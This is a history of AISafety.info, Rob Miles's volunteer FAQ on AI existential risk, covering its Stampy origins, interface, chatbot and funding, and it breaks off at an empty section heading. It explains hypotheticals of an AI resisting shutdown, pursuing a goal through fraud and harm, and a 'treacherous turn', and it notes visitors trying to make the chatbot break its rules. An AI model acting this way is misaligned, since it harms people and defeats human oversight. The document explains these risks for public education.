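# AISafety.info: the development of Rob Miles's public FAQ on AI risk

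## From a volunteer project called Stampy to aisafety.info, up to 2023

AISafety.info is a free website that answers questions about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. Rob Miles, who makes educational YouTube videos about AI, started the project, and volunteers wrote its first answers and most of its software. They wrote the answers for newcomers, sceptics, and people who were already worried and wanted to know how to help.

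The site is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Most of its answers relate to the technical problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Those who fear AGI argue that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction, because it could not reach its goal if someone switched it off. Others find this far-fetched, and from early on the volunteers collected objections as well as questions.

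### Rob Miles and the stamp collector

The Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021) introduced Miles as a science communicator focused on AI safety. By then he had been explaining the subject on video for years. One of his early appearances was in an eight-minute video that Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, released on 17 June 2015, according to TheTVDB's catalogue entry *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020). The Stampy project takes its name from the thought experiment in that video.

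A stamp enthusiast builds a machine with an internet connection and an accurate model of the world. The machine considers every sequence of data it could send over the next year, predicts how many stamps its owner would have at the end, and sends the sequence with the highest number. Most sequences achieve nothing. A fairly good one buys stamps at online auctions. Better ones use fraud or take over the world's printing presses, and near the top of the ranking, the machine breaks down anything that contains the right chemical elements, including people. It does this without any built-in hostility, because it scores plans only by the number of stamps, so nothing else that people value counts against a plan.

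Viewers objected that a machine whose only goal was to collect stamps would be stupid, because an intelligent one would have complex goals or be able to choose its own. Miles argued in a later video that skill in reaching a goal is separate from the worth of the goal. Other objections kept arriving under his videos, often from people who did not know that anyone had already answered them, and he could not reply to them all.

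Stampy began as a bot on Miles's server on Discord, a chat service. It relayed questions from the comments on his YouTube videos to volunteers on the server, who could work out replies together. The volunteers treated the bot as a character, calling it "he" in their forum posts, and the whole project came to share its name.

The volunteers stored their questions and answers on a site called Stampy's Wiki. In early 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a call for volunteer writers for Miles's alignment explainer, according to the entry *Rob Miles* in an index to the blog. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, an undated post from the wiki period, describes a trial at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in which four students, all very new to AI, wrote answers for three hours a week over six weeks. The students reported that the work engaged them more than ordinary study,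 and the developers added features after watching how the students used the software. Self-reports from four students are weak evidence even about engagement, and they don't show whether the answers were correct.

### A place to send questions

In 2022 a beginner could find plenty of material on AI risk, but it was scattered across forum posts, papers, videos and courses, and only an insider would know which piece answered which question. On 7 June 2022 Aryeh Englander opened a thread for "dumb" questions about AGI safety on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. The thread drew 526 comments, according to *AI Questions Open Threads*, LessWrong's index of such threads. Some of the interest may have come from a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had published on the forum two days earlier.

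Miles's volunteers took over the format with Englander's permission. They promised a thread every month but posted seven between July 2022 and July 2023. These drew 542 comments on LessWrong, only slightly more than Englander's single thread. However, the volunteers also posted threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

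The threads were also meant to supply material for the FAQ, and contributors agreed to let the volunteers reuse their posts. Questioners did not need to search for an existing answer first, but the volunteers asked them to put only one question in each comment. People who replied could link to Stampy's answer and then improve it, or write a somewhat longer answer than the question needed so that it would also help someone with a similar question.

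The questions varied widely. In September 2022 one participant asked why nobody simply advised pulling the plug, and another asked whether turning off an AGI would be murder. In January 2023 someone requested a standard reply to the argument that alarm about AI is only a fashion, because people have always likened the mind to their latest machine, once the steam engine and now the computer. The reply also had to work for people who had no concept of computation. Requests like this one required the volunteers to write new text, rather than just list links, because they could not assume what readers already knew.

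### From Stampy to aisafety.info

In the July 2022 thread, the project was still called Stampy. The volunteers, who wanted to attract editors before readers, described it as a future "single point of access" to the field and admitted that it was not ready for people to send to all their friends.

Feedback on the July thread was that the name Stampy would not be serious enough for serious people. The volunteers agreed, and in *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, the thread of 8 September 2022, they wrote that they were working on a more professional visual design for the same content. In a postscript to the thread of 1 November, they said that they had built it and called it Alignment.Wiki. They added that they would probably move again, to aisafety.info, and invited opinions.

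They had made the move by 26 January 2023, when they presented aisafety.info as Stampy's "professional-looking face" in another thread titled *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*. The new address suits a site for newcomers better than Alignment.Wiki, because they are more likely to recognise the words "AI safety" than to know what "alignment" means in this field.

The Stampy name remained in use. In April 2023 the writers signed an update, *Stampy's AI Safety Info new distillations 2*, as coming from the AI Safety Info website "and its more playful clone Stampy". The title put Stampy's name back in front of the more sober one, and the volunteers used the same combination in their October forum announcement. In an undated guide for programmers on StampyAI, its account on the code-sharing service GitHub, the group likewise offers stampy.ai as the version for readers who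 find existential risk "too serious". Running both sites took little work, because the guide explains how to point an additional domain at the same program. The volunteers could therefore change the project's public face without moving any answers.

AISafety.com, whose name invites confusion, is a separate partner site, owned and funded by Søren Elverlin, that lists courses, communities, jobs and other resources.

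### How an answer reached the site

By 2023 the volunteers had replaced the wiki with three linked tools. A visitor who typed a question into the search box and found no suitable answer could click "I'm asking something else". This added the question to a table of incoming questions in Coda, an online service that combines documents with databases.

Editors wrote each answer in a Google Doc. Below the answer were a list of alternative phrasings, a list of related questions to offer readers, and a scratchpad for notes. One undated document by the editors of AISafety.info contains a draft answer about the site's purpose. The editors write that they want to inform people about the risk of extinction, not advocate a particular policy, and that they try to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree, which is often. Both lists are still empty. In the scratchpad, someone plans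 another article about who writes and funds the site, probably linked only from the page footer, and records a colleague's remark that the answer resembles an existing one.

Next a parser, a program that splits a text into its labelled parts, copied the document into Coda, and the website displayed the answer from there. StampyAI say they used Google Docs, even though Coda can also hold text, so that visitors could suggest changes in the document for editors to review.

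Answers could therefore still be edited after publication. By October 2023, every answer had an edit button in its corner, as the volunteers explained in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, their announcement to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The button opened the answer's Google Doc, where readers could comment on the text or suggest changes. Readers could also mark an answer as helpful, which increased a counter in Coda. The developers had no test copy of the counter table, so any experiment would change the live site, and they told new programmers to think carefully before touching it.

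This arrangement made errors easy to report but could not ensure that anyone qualified would notice them, which mattered because many of the project's writers were still learning the subject. The team knew this, and in a 2023 funding application on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, AISafety.info named Miles as quality control manager and promised more contact with experts. The volunteers also held back publicity until the answers were good enough. Miles would present the site to his YouTube audience only once he was satisfied with it.

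### Fellowships, write-a-thons and money

The volunteers called their writing distillation, which means rewriting scattered technical material as a short, clear answer that links to its sources. The work was slow, and in early 2023 the project began to pay for it. The first Distillation Fellowship, planned to start in mid-February, offered up to five writers $2,500 a month to edit full-time for three months, working with each other and Miles. The January thread had already advised would-be applicants to start by writing something for the site.

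A second fellowship followed, and both had finished by October 2023. Steven Kaas led the fellows, a remote group of five to ten people, and developed the quality checks. Another organiser, who goes by plex, had kept the project going for two and a half years, according to the Manifund application. The writers posted monthly lists of new answers on the forums. By the time of the application, the site had about three hundred answers, with hundreds more in progress.

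Between fellowships, the project ran write-a-thons, events of a few days where anyone could add content. These were also a way to recruit, since participants could go on to become fellows. The third write-a-thon ran from 6 to 9 October 2023.

The money came from a few funders who already cared about existential risk. In its application, AISafety.info reported fellowship funding of about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Rick Schwall, a representative of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, had approached the team and offered to fund the first fellowship. Five writers at the advertised rate would have cost $37,500 for three months, so the roughly $100,000 was enough for two full cohorts with some left over. Lightspeed Grants had offered a further $75,000 for an additional fellowship.

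The applicants acknowledged that the money might be wasted because the answers might never become good enough for a full launch. They also considered that the site might succeed in spreading the field's common views and still do harm, either because those views were wrong or because readers absorbed only part of them. For example, someone who learned that AI will be enormously powerful, but not that alignment is hard, might decide to build it.

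The team had less success raising money for programmers than for writers. It had asked Lightspeed for a larger sum to pay developers, but didn't get it. An application to Open Philanthropy, a much bigger foundation, was still pending, and it included plans to hire developers and a chief executive if more money came in. Meanwhile, the people maintaining the interface and building a prototype chatbot worked in their free time. In October 2023, a redesign was already planned, but the volunteers were still asking on the forums for someone to lead it.

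## The expanding-question interface and the 2023 soft launch

The interface that the volunteers wanted to redesign in October 2023 was itself an attempt to fix a common problem with FAQs. When they advertised the first fellowship early that year, they complained that an FAQ is usually either "too long so you can't find your question" or "too short so it doesn't answer your question". A newcomer can read twenty questions about AI in a minute, but they probably won't include a sceptic's unusual objection. A list of three hundred is more likely to include it, but few newcomers will read that far, and they may not recognise their own question if an expert has phrased it.

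An author can avoid the problem by writing for one kind of reader. The volunteers wanted a single link that would suit all their readers, so they needed a large collection. They hid most of it until a reader's choices brought up the relevant part.

### How readers found an answer

The page started with a search box and a few example questions. When a reader clicked on a question, the answer opened on the same page, with related questions underneath that the editors had chosen for that answer. Opening one of these brought up its own related questions. The volunteers called this a "tab explosion in one page", because someone following the same links on an ordinary website would have ended up with a dozen browser tabs. A "show more questions" option at the bottom added others with no particular connection to the last answer.

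Readers could type a question into the search box, which matched it to stored questions by meaning instead of exact words. Semantic search programs generally use a language model to turn each stored question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. They do the same with the visitor's query and return the stored questions whose lists are closest. This helps beginners, who often don't know the usual terms. The forum participant who asked in 2022 why nobody advised pulling the plug would have found little with a keyword search, because the matching answer is about turning the AI off. By late 2022 the search ran in the visitor's browser, using Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow.

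If the search found nothing suitable, the visitor could request a new answer on anything about AI safety, however basic or advanced. The editors learned from these requests what the collection lacked, but the requests were of little immediate use to visitors, who would have to come back after someone had written the answer.

The team therefore planned to have a chatbot answer rare questions. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), slides dated 13 April, describes a prototype that would find passages relevant to a query and have a language model write an answer from them. In October the chatbot was still a prototype, separate from the main page, and the human-written answers covered only the more common questions.

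Taking requests from everyone also produced duplicates, because people ask the same thing in many ways. An undated editors' draft on why anyone should work on safety before AGI exists begins with a note to merge it with an article already on the site. It ends with a link to another duplicate, which asks whether it is too early to worry when AIs are not yet as smart as rats. Each phrasing might help a different visitor find the answer, but answering each one separately would have made the collection longer without adding anything. The editors could instead list them as alternative phrasings of a single question.

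### The open questions in the web address

Each question had a short code, usually four characters long. The "state" part of the page's web address contained the codes of the questions on display. According to *Stampy UI*, StampyAI's undated guide for programmers, this part controlled whether each question was open, collapsed, or only offered as related. In the guide's example, `state=6568_`, the underscore after the code meant that the question was open.

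The page's URL changed as readers opened questions, so they could copy it to share a particular selection of answers. The writers used this in April 2023 to announce a month's work. Their link contained 25 codes and opened all 25 answers on one page. A forum user replying to a beginner could link to two or three answers in the same way.

A link could also contain a search instead of a selection, and by default it brought up five results. Other settings let websites embed the search box without aisafety.info's header and footer, and choose whether answers opened on their own pages or on aisafety.info. The volunteers could then reach readers who never visited their front page. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, aisafety.info's Manifund application, reported that several groups wanted to use the material, including the Campaign for AI Safety.

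### Three linked questions

When a reader opens "Why can't we just turn the AI off if it starts to misbehave?", the address changes to include `5611_`, because the question's code is 5611. A version of the answer appears in *Why can't we just turn the AI off*, a page from a developer's preview of the later design, though the wording may have changed since 2023. According to that page, an off switch might make a system safer, but a capable enough AI could prevent people from using it. The page explains why an AI would want to do this by comparing it to a parent who cares deeply about a child. Even a parent with no concern for their own life would have a reason to stay alive, because the child needs them.

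The editors' working document for this answer also states that researchers are trying to build systems that accept correction, but that how to do so is unclear even in simple cases. The first two related questions it lists are "What is instrumental convergence?" and one about why people can't simply give an AI a timer that switches it off.

The reader next opens the question on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The answer generalizes the point about the parent. The question about the timer, from the first answer, is still on the page, and the reader opens it third. All three answers are now open, along with any other questions their editors attached to them.

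The same question could appear under several others, whereas each item in a strict tree, such as the folders on a computer, has only one parent. An AI with a timer has the same reason to disable it as an AI with an off switch, so an editor could sensibly list instrumental convergence under both the timer question and the off-switch question. An editor might also list the off-switch question under instrumental convergence as an example, and the reader could then go round in a circle.

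The draft about starting safety work early shows how one answer could connect separate topics. Two of its four related questions are about how soon AGI will arrive. The other two are about ways alignment might fail: the "sharp left turn", where a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not, and the "treacherous turn", where a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. If the site had been arranged as a tree, an editor would have had to file this answer under one topic, and readers coming from the other would have been less likely to see it.

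A network suits readers whose objections lead from one to the next. Someone who doubts that an AI would resist shutdown may then ask about using a timer, and later whether any of this will happen soon enough to matter. The volunteers couldn't predict the order, so they prepared many possible follow-up questions. But a network has no natural end, and readers couldn't easily tell how much of a subject they had covered.

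### The soft launch

The volunteers published *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* on 5 October 2023, at 22:13 UTC on LessWrong and seven minutes later on the Effective Altruism Forum. The site had 280 live answers and hundreds of drafts. After two fellowships, they thought it was ready for criticism from people who knew the field. They asked for six kinds of feedback, roughly in this order of priority:

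1. factual or logical errors, especially ones that are hard to spot
2. important information missing from the answers
3. passages that are difficult to understand
4. places where the writing could be more engaging
5. oversights
6. questions to add

They particularly wanted to hear from specialists, and offered to arrange calls with anyone willing to advise on their own area. A full launch to the general public would follow once the volunteers were confident in the site. On Manifund, Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, called this a "hard launch", with a video for Miles's large YouTube audience.

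It made sense to check for errors before clarity. Forum regulars were well placed to notice bad arguments, but they already knew the vocabulary, so they were much less able to judge what would confuse a newcomer. Their approval would have been weak evidence that the site worked for the YouTube viewers who were supposed to come next.

The two posts drew eleven comments, including the team's replies, and none identified a factual or logical error. The answers may still have contained errors, since readers could also comment in the Google Docs or fill in a form, and finding a subtle mistake among 280 answers takes far longer than noticing an awkward page. Most criticism on the forums was about the interface, although one reader also found the introduction hard to follow without background knowledge.

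### What readers disliked about the interface

The most detailed complaint came from a LessWrong user who liked the content but found the interface "very counterintuitive". The user expected closing a question to also close everything opened beneath it, but the page became more cluttered with every question. The only ways to clear it were to click the Stampy logo or to delete the end of the web address and reload. The second method worked because the address contained the list of questions, but few newcomers would think to try it.

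The same user couldn't tell which question had led to which. The page had only two visual levels, with unopened questions shifted slightly sideways. Some questions also seemed unrelated to the one above. On an ordinary website, the user might have decided to read everything under an interesting subtopic, but found this design "pretty demotivating" for that. The user suggested more levels of indentation and different colours for starting questions, questions that led to others, and questions that led nowhere.

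Kaas, who posts on LessWrong as Steven K, agreed that the design was confusing. He said the team had already been planning to change how questions opened and closed but had not settled the details. He was less sure about the random questions. Apart from those added by "show more questions", he said, every question on the page should have come from the related list of a question the user had opened. If the user had seen others, that was a bug, and he asked for an example.

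His explanation suggests that much of the apparent randomness was the network working as intended. A question left over from two answers ago looks random to someone who has forgotten where it came from. Links between questions also make closing them awkward. If two open answers both list instrumental convergence and the reader closes one of them, there is still a reason to keep that question on the page. Closing a parent folder hides its children, but applying the same rule here would sometimes have removed a question that the reader still wanted. The developers could have adopted the rule anyway, or shown the reader's path more clearly, but better colours alone would not have settled what closing a question should do.

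Another reader objected to the glossary, which put a dotted underline beneath technical terms and displayed a definition when the cursor moved over one. The site underlined every occurrence of a term, so a paragraph that mentioned AGI several times had several underlines. The reader thought underlining the first would be enough. Kaas called this reasonable and promised to pass it on, but noted that someone who met a later, unmarked instance might not realise that the glossary defined the term. This risk was greater than in an ordinary article because readers could open answers in any order and might skip the one with the underline.

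Someone also asked for the page to scroll automatically after a click so that the whole answer was visible. A reply said that its writer had never noticed this problem before but now kept noticing it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter described a similar project they had wanted to build, more like a questionnaire, which would guide readers through the main concerns and points of debate. Newcomers would not have to choose their next question in such a design, but its designers would decide which objections they saw first.

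Hiding most of the collection let the volunteers include many questions without showing a long list, but part of the original trade-off remained because they still had to choose a length for each answer. Kaas acknowledged this in his replies, writing that a short text leaves gaps in the argument, while filling them makes it too long or too narrow to serve as an overview.

### A table of contents

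In December 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, made a table of contents for the site. He thought the interface suited beginners better than readers who wanted an overview. Someone about to teach a course, for example, might want to know everything the site had on a topic before reading any of it. The expanding questions could not easily show this, since most of them stayed hidden until the reader opened another question.

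When the volunteers advertised the first fellowship, a commenter had raised a related concern, that newcomers need a different presentation from other readers. The commenter recommended a guide to software documentation that distinguishes four purposes for which people look things up. The volunteers had hoped that one interface would adapt to everyone. Segerie's list shows that at least one experienced reader found it easier to add a second entry point. The list required no changes to the answers or the links between them, but someone would have to update it as the collection grew.

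### How many people visited

In July 2023, a team member told a LessWrong user that the site had about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its various addresses. The team member expected far more once Miles was satisfied with the quality and the team began to publicize the site. Steven K, replying to the same user, called the traffic "pretty low". Later that year, in the comments on the Manifund application, he reported 15,000 visitors in the previous 30 days, not including those from the soft launch.

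The July figure covers several addresses, and Kaas did not say which ones his included, so comparing the two does not show that the site lost a quarter of its readers. He also warned that a single month was a poor guide to the longer term, because the volunteers had been working on the front page and the answers and had done hardly any publicity beyond a few link posts.

To judge the expanding questions, the team would have needed to know how many visitors opened a second or third question and whether they found what they came for. Even a reliable count of unique visitors would not show this. Such counts usually measure browsers or devices, so one person with a phone and a laptop may appear twice, and a visitor who left after three seconds counts the same as one who opened ten answers. The team planned to run A/B tests, which compare the behavior of visitors who see different versions of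 a page.

The LessWrong user wanted to know how many visitors went on to get involved in AI safety, but the team's replies gave no number. On Manifund, Rachel Weinberg asked how long people spent on the site on average, what kinds of users it attracted and how it helped them. Kaas gave her the visitor count and mentioned the site's articles on its goals and how it hoped to make a difference, but he had no figures for time spent or types of user.

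## The redesigned site, its chatbot and its finances, 2024 to 2026

In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the volunteers had announced that they would first redesign the front end, then carry out a deeper overhaul that would make a chatbot more prominent. Most likely around mid-2024, the developers replaced the expanding questions with a separate page for each answer, a sidebar for moving between sections, and a new home page.

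The evidence for this date is indirect. The developers tested the new design at a web address containing the word "redesign" and the username Aprillion, which belongs to Peter Hozák. *AISafety.com*, a forum post about the partner site, credits him with writing a reading guide borrowed from AISafety.info. Screen recordings show members of the public using the new chatbot by 24 June 2024. A copy of the test site from 6 October 2024 has AISafety.info's answer to "What is aisafety.info about?" on its own page. The new format therefore existed by then, but the public site may have switched to it earlier or later.

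Each page's address consists of the question's four-character code and usually its title, so readers can see what a link is about before clicking. They couldn't do this when the address was a string of codes. According to the January 2026 version of StampyAI's guide for programmers, the answers still passed from Google Docs through Coda to the website.

The guide still described parts of the old site long after the redesign. A copy from November 2025 explained the old setting that controlled which questions were open, and recommended stampy.ai to readers who found the subject too serious. The January version mentions neither, and lists the home page and the question page as separate parts of the program. The developers no longer advertised stampy.ai, though it may still have worked. By then Stampy was mainly the name of the chatbot.

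### The home page in March 2026

The entry *AISafety.info* in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, includes the text of the home page from 20 March 2026. In a banner at the top, the team asked visitors to take a three-minute survey to help it set its strategy and priorities. Below the banner were the headline "Smarter-than-human AI may come soon" and a warning that such AI could lead to human extinction.

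Two buttons followed. "Wait, AI will do what?" was for visitors who were confused by the headline, and "I need more arguments" was for those who understood it but weren't convinced. The page then linked to four articles, each with a claim for its title: that AI is progressing quickly, that it may have goals, that it could defeat humanity in a conflict, and that experts are very worried.

The page had a link for people who wanted to help, then invited visitors to ask Stampy anything about AI safety. It suggested three questions: whether AIs are conscious, what an intelligence explosion is, and what the orthogonality thesis is. The orthogonality thesis is the usual name for Miles's reply to viewers who thought a stamp-collecting machine would have to be stupid. A note warned that Stampy can be inaccurate and told visitors to verify its sources.

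The four "advanced sections" came last. "Beyond the basics" went deeper into the ideas, and the other three covered predictions about future AI, technical research on alignment, and AI governance (the institutions and policies that might manage AI). The footer linked to pages for donors, programmers and writers, and named Ashgro, an American charity, as the project's legal home.

The 2023 page had opened with a search box and a few example questions, so visitors had to bring a question or pick one. The 2026 page opened with a claim they could object to, which suits people who have never thought about the subject and wouldn't know what to type. It is also somewhat closer to the questionnaire that a forum commenter had wanted in 2023, and has the same drawback that the designers decide which doubts to deal with first. A visitor who doubts that AI systems have goals can go straight to the second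 claim. Someone who thinks the subject distracts from present-day harms has no obvious link to click and would have to try the chatbot or look through the sections.

Length became a problem again when the team asked LessWrong users, in AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, to criticise its new introductory articles. One commenter thought that no article could answer every reader's favourite objection and still be short enough to finish, and suggested putting objections in collapsible sections. The 2023 site had presented its entire collection in a similar way, but collapsing only a few objections within a finished article would keep the main argument in one place. The team asked for examples, and whether links to separate pages would work as well. The commenter thought that links interrupted reading more.

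### How the chatbot answers

The chatbot's 2023 prototype used a language model to write its first answer to every question. It offered human-written answers only through suggested follow-up questions, and showed those answers on a darker background so that readers could tell them apart.

The later version reverses the order. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, an undated page, Stampy shows a human-written answer from the site if there is one that matches the question. If not, it generates an answer in three steps:

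1. The program searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts about AI safety for passages relevant to the question.
2. It puts these passages into the context window of a language model, which is the text that the model can draw on as it writes, and instructs the model to summarise them.
3. It displays the summary with links to the sources.

This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without it, a language model answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and which readers can't inspect. With RAG, the team can add a new article to the collection without retraining the model. The 2023 prototype cut each text into fixed-size pieces and stored them in a database that could find the pieces closest in meaning to a question. The site's search box matched questions in much the same way.

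Stampy's answers can still be wrong because the search may fetch the wrong passages, the model may misrepresent the right ones, or the source may be mistaken. AISafety.info acknowledges that Stampy will sometimes make things up, and advises readers to check the sources when in doubt. That helps readers who are willing to open a source and able to follow it, but much of the alignment literature is written for specialists, and a newcomer may have come to Stampy because they couldn't follow it. So it matters that visitors get a human-written answer when one exists.

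On 25 June 2024, a visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" into the chatbot and received a generated answer, even though the editors had written one. The chatbot evidently recognised questions that visitors clicked on as suggestions, but not questions they typed. A team member who watched the recording proposed matching typed questions by meaning, as the site's search had done since 2022. The undated description may have been written after the team made this change, or it may describe what the team intended.

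### What the recordings showed

This case comes from *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a team member's notes on how people used the chatbot. The team member watched all the available recordings that involved the chatbot, from early June to the beginning of August 2024. The recordings came from Matomo, a web analytics service that lets a site's owners replay visitors' sessions.

The notes show what sort of thing happened but not how often, because they don't include the number of recordings or the percentage that were developer tests. According to the notes, developers accounted for most of the early use. The reviewer eventually learned to identify developer tests by the "redesign" address beside the time and date, though most were obvious anyway.

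Many visitors scrolled around very briefly and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer went on to a second question, which was almost always another suggestion. The reviewer concluded that most interest was very casual. In 2023 the team had been unable to tell funders how people used the site, and these notes give at least a partial answer. They also suggest that the few questions the team chose to display influenced what people read more than the chatbot's ability to answer any question did.

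A few visitors asked sincere questions of their own. On 24 June, someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI that badly wanted to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective. The same day, a game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice on moving into AI safety. A visitor in Iowa suggested an alignment principle based on looking for outcomes that benefit everyone, and had to rephrase the question a few times before Stampy understood it. Others wrote in Spanish or Chinese, apparently successfully. The reviewer found Stampy's replies to the sincere questions satisfactory, but this was one insider's opinion, and the notes contain no record of the replies being checked against their sources.

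Some questions also went unanswered. A visitor who asked whether AI would kill everyone, the site's central question, got an error message. On 28 June, another asked why people assume that future AI will be much smarter than humans, and had no reply after several minutes. The reviewer thought both were temporary faults unrelated to the wording of the questions. A third visitor asked whether to expect "warning shots", smaller disasters that would alert people before an unrecoverable one, and got a human-written answer only one line long.

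Some replies began "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources. The reviewer traced this, and nearly all the other odd behaviour, to one bug. The program gave the model a summary of the conversation so far, and the summary wrongly included the question the visitor had just asked. The reviewer had worked out a fix. Many of the developers' tests seem to have been attempts to understand the same problem.

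Several visitors were curious about Stampy itself. It ran on Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, and its replies often named Anthropic as its maker or even identified it as Claude. When one visitor asked whether Anthropic worked with the Stampy team, it replied that it didn't know. The reviewer wanted better instructions to the model to prevent this confusion. A few people tried to get Stampy to break its rules, without much success, which the reviewer credited to Claude.

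### Grants and the appeal to keep Stampy alive

In 2024 the project received $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $47,000 for "AI Safety Info", followed by $60,000 in brackets. The bracketed figures appear to be speculation grants, the fund's term for advances on the final recommendations. For seven organisations, including AISafety.info, the advance was larger than the final recommendation. These differences total about $847,000, which matches the $0.85 million that the fund says it distributed in excess of its recommendations. AISafety.info's total was therefore $60,000, which is $13,000 more than its evaluators recommended.

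The money came from Jaan Tallinn, the round's only funder, and went through Ashgro. It was a tiny part of a round that distributed $19.86 million. At the project's usual spending of about $12,000 a month, the money would have lasted five months.

Other grants helped indirectly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on its grants, lists $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a partner organisation. The grant paid for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time staff for a year, web domains and other expenses. The organisation had built, maintained or worked closely with about fifteen projects, including AISafety.info, so the site's share may have been small. It also received $91,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, a copy of the fund's list from March 2026. That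 list is roughly alphabetical and has no entry for AISafety.info between AI Safety Camp and AI Standards Lab, so the site received nothing in that round unless it is listed under another name.

At one point several staff members came off the payroll because money was short. The team then published an undated appeal titled "Keep Stampy Alive", which began, "Stampy is about to die." The team said a skeleton crew had cut spending to $6,000 a month, and asked the public for $40,000, which it estimated would last three to four months. At the reduced rate the money would have lasted more than six months, so the team must have planned to return to its usual spending.

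Very few of the site's readers gave through the appeal. A February 2026 copy of the donation page, AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, showed $375 from five supporters. By May, AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive* showed $395, enough to run the site for about two days at the reduced rate. Large donors may have given privately, so these totals may not include all of the project's income.

The donation page may not have helped. The February copy still had a much older description of the project above the appeal. According to that description, donations would pay for more distillation fellowships, and the team planned to redesign the site. It also mentioned hiring a chief executive. In the appeal, the team instead committed to finishing a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded.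 With more money, the team would also make short videos, translate articles, run meetings on outreach, and turn the chatbot into an assistant for clearer reasoning.

### Work in 2026 and the missing video

The project remained active in 2026, with the programmers' guide in January, the visitor survey in March and at least one apparently new answer. *Your personalised AI Safety research feed*, a website that collects recent work in the field, lists "What is a representation theorem?" from Stampy, dated 26 February 2026. Such theorems give the conditions under which someone's preferences between uncertain outcomes can be described as maximising the expected value of a single quantity, utility. Few newcomers would ask about this, so someone was still adding specialist answers while the introductory articles were most prominent on the home page.

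The full launch, which depended on a video by Miles, is harder to trace. By then he was mainly an adviser to the project, and his videos were largely separate from it.

On 23 January 2025, melissasamworth (2025) posted *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video* on the Effective Altruism Forum on the team's behalf, asking users to review the script. The video was to be an overview for the home page, presented by Miles, and the team intended to film it soon. People who worked on other causes had told the team that most material on AI safety was too technical or too specific. People who already worried about AI had said that explaining the risk to friends was tiring and easy to get wrong, so the team wanted to give them something they could send instead. The post encouraged them to show the script to friends and relatives who were not convinced. Showing it to them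 was a better test than the 2023 soft launch, which had mostly reached people who already knew the arguments.

In its request for feedback on the introductory articles, AISafety.info also wrote that Miles was making a video to accompany them, which would link to the articles and bring "a big influx of viewers". The team expected the articles to get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views.

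The launch that the volunteers described in 2023, with a video sending a large audience to a finished site, does not appear to have taken place by May 2026. The home page had no video on 20 March 2026. The May copy of the appeal still listed finishing a video with Miles among the team's commitments, although the text may not have changed since it was written. Miles could have mentioned the site elsewhere on his channel.

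## How the site argues for existential risk to newcomers

The home page of March 2026 opened with a warning about human extinction, but the site covers only some of the ways AI could cause it. *What is this site about?*, an undated page, sets three conditions for the risks the site covers. The harm must be on the scale of human extinction, it must come from future systems that can outsmart people, and those systems must be acting in ways their designers and users did not intend. An attack by a terrorist who used AI to design a virus would not meet the last condition, because the AI would be following instructions.

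The writers promise, as in the editors' draft, to inform people without advocating a particular policy and to "represent all of the major positions" where AI safety researchers disagree. In the October 2024 copy of the page, AISafety.info promised only to "mention" those positions. The new promise is stronger, because a writer can mention a view in half a sentence without giving anyone's reasons for holding it. The site could still argue hard that the risk is real without backing any policy. It could also leave out people who think the whole subject is mistaken, since most of them are not AI safety researchers.

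### From a short overview to two introductions

In 2023 the site's introduction opened with the claim that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable". After the soft launch, a LessWrong user read it while trying to imagine knowing nothing about AI, and asked, "Capable of what?" The user also asked what kind of systems these were and how they would attain superhuman skill. The user thought anyone without the fundamentals would probably give up at the sentence about human extinction. The team replied that it would try to make the section work without background knowledge, and that in this case there was room for a bit more text and some links.

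AISafety.info's later overview, *Intro to AI safety*, answers the user's first question. It lists writing human-like text, playing Go, coding, and modelling how proteins fold as things AI can do. It still doesn't explain how AI would become superhuman or why a badly designed system would kill everyone. A newcomer who wants reasons has to look for them in the links or the sidebar.

By 2025 the team had written longer introductions as both a series of short articles, each defending one claim, and a single essay. A new page, also called *Intro to AI safety*, summarises the series and offers the essay as an alternative. Sceptics can use the series to find the claim they reject and read only the arguments for it. Readers of the essay don't have to choose among claims, but they have to follow the writers' order.

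The team reposted the series on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for feedback. According to LessWrong's index of posts, *AI Alignment Intro Materials*, steps 1 to 4 appeared on LessWrong on 16 April 2025 and steps 5 and 6 on 28 May. AISafety.info also posted steps 7 to 11. The index is meant for people who already accept that AI is a risk, so newcomers were unlikely to find the articles that way. About a year later, the posts for steps 1 to 6 had only three comments between them.

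Other groups make the case in similar words. *AI Safety and Why It Matters*, a page by the local group Durham AI Safety, opens with almost the same claim as the summary of the series does, so a badly worded step in the argument could mislead people who never visit AISafety.info.

### The step-by-step argument

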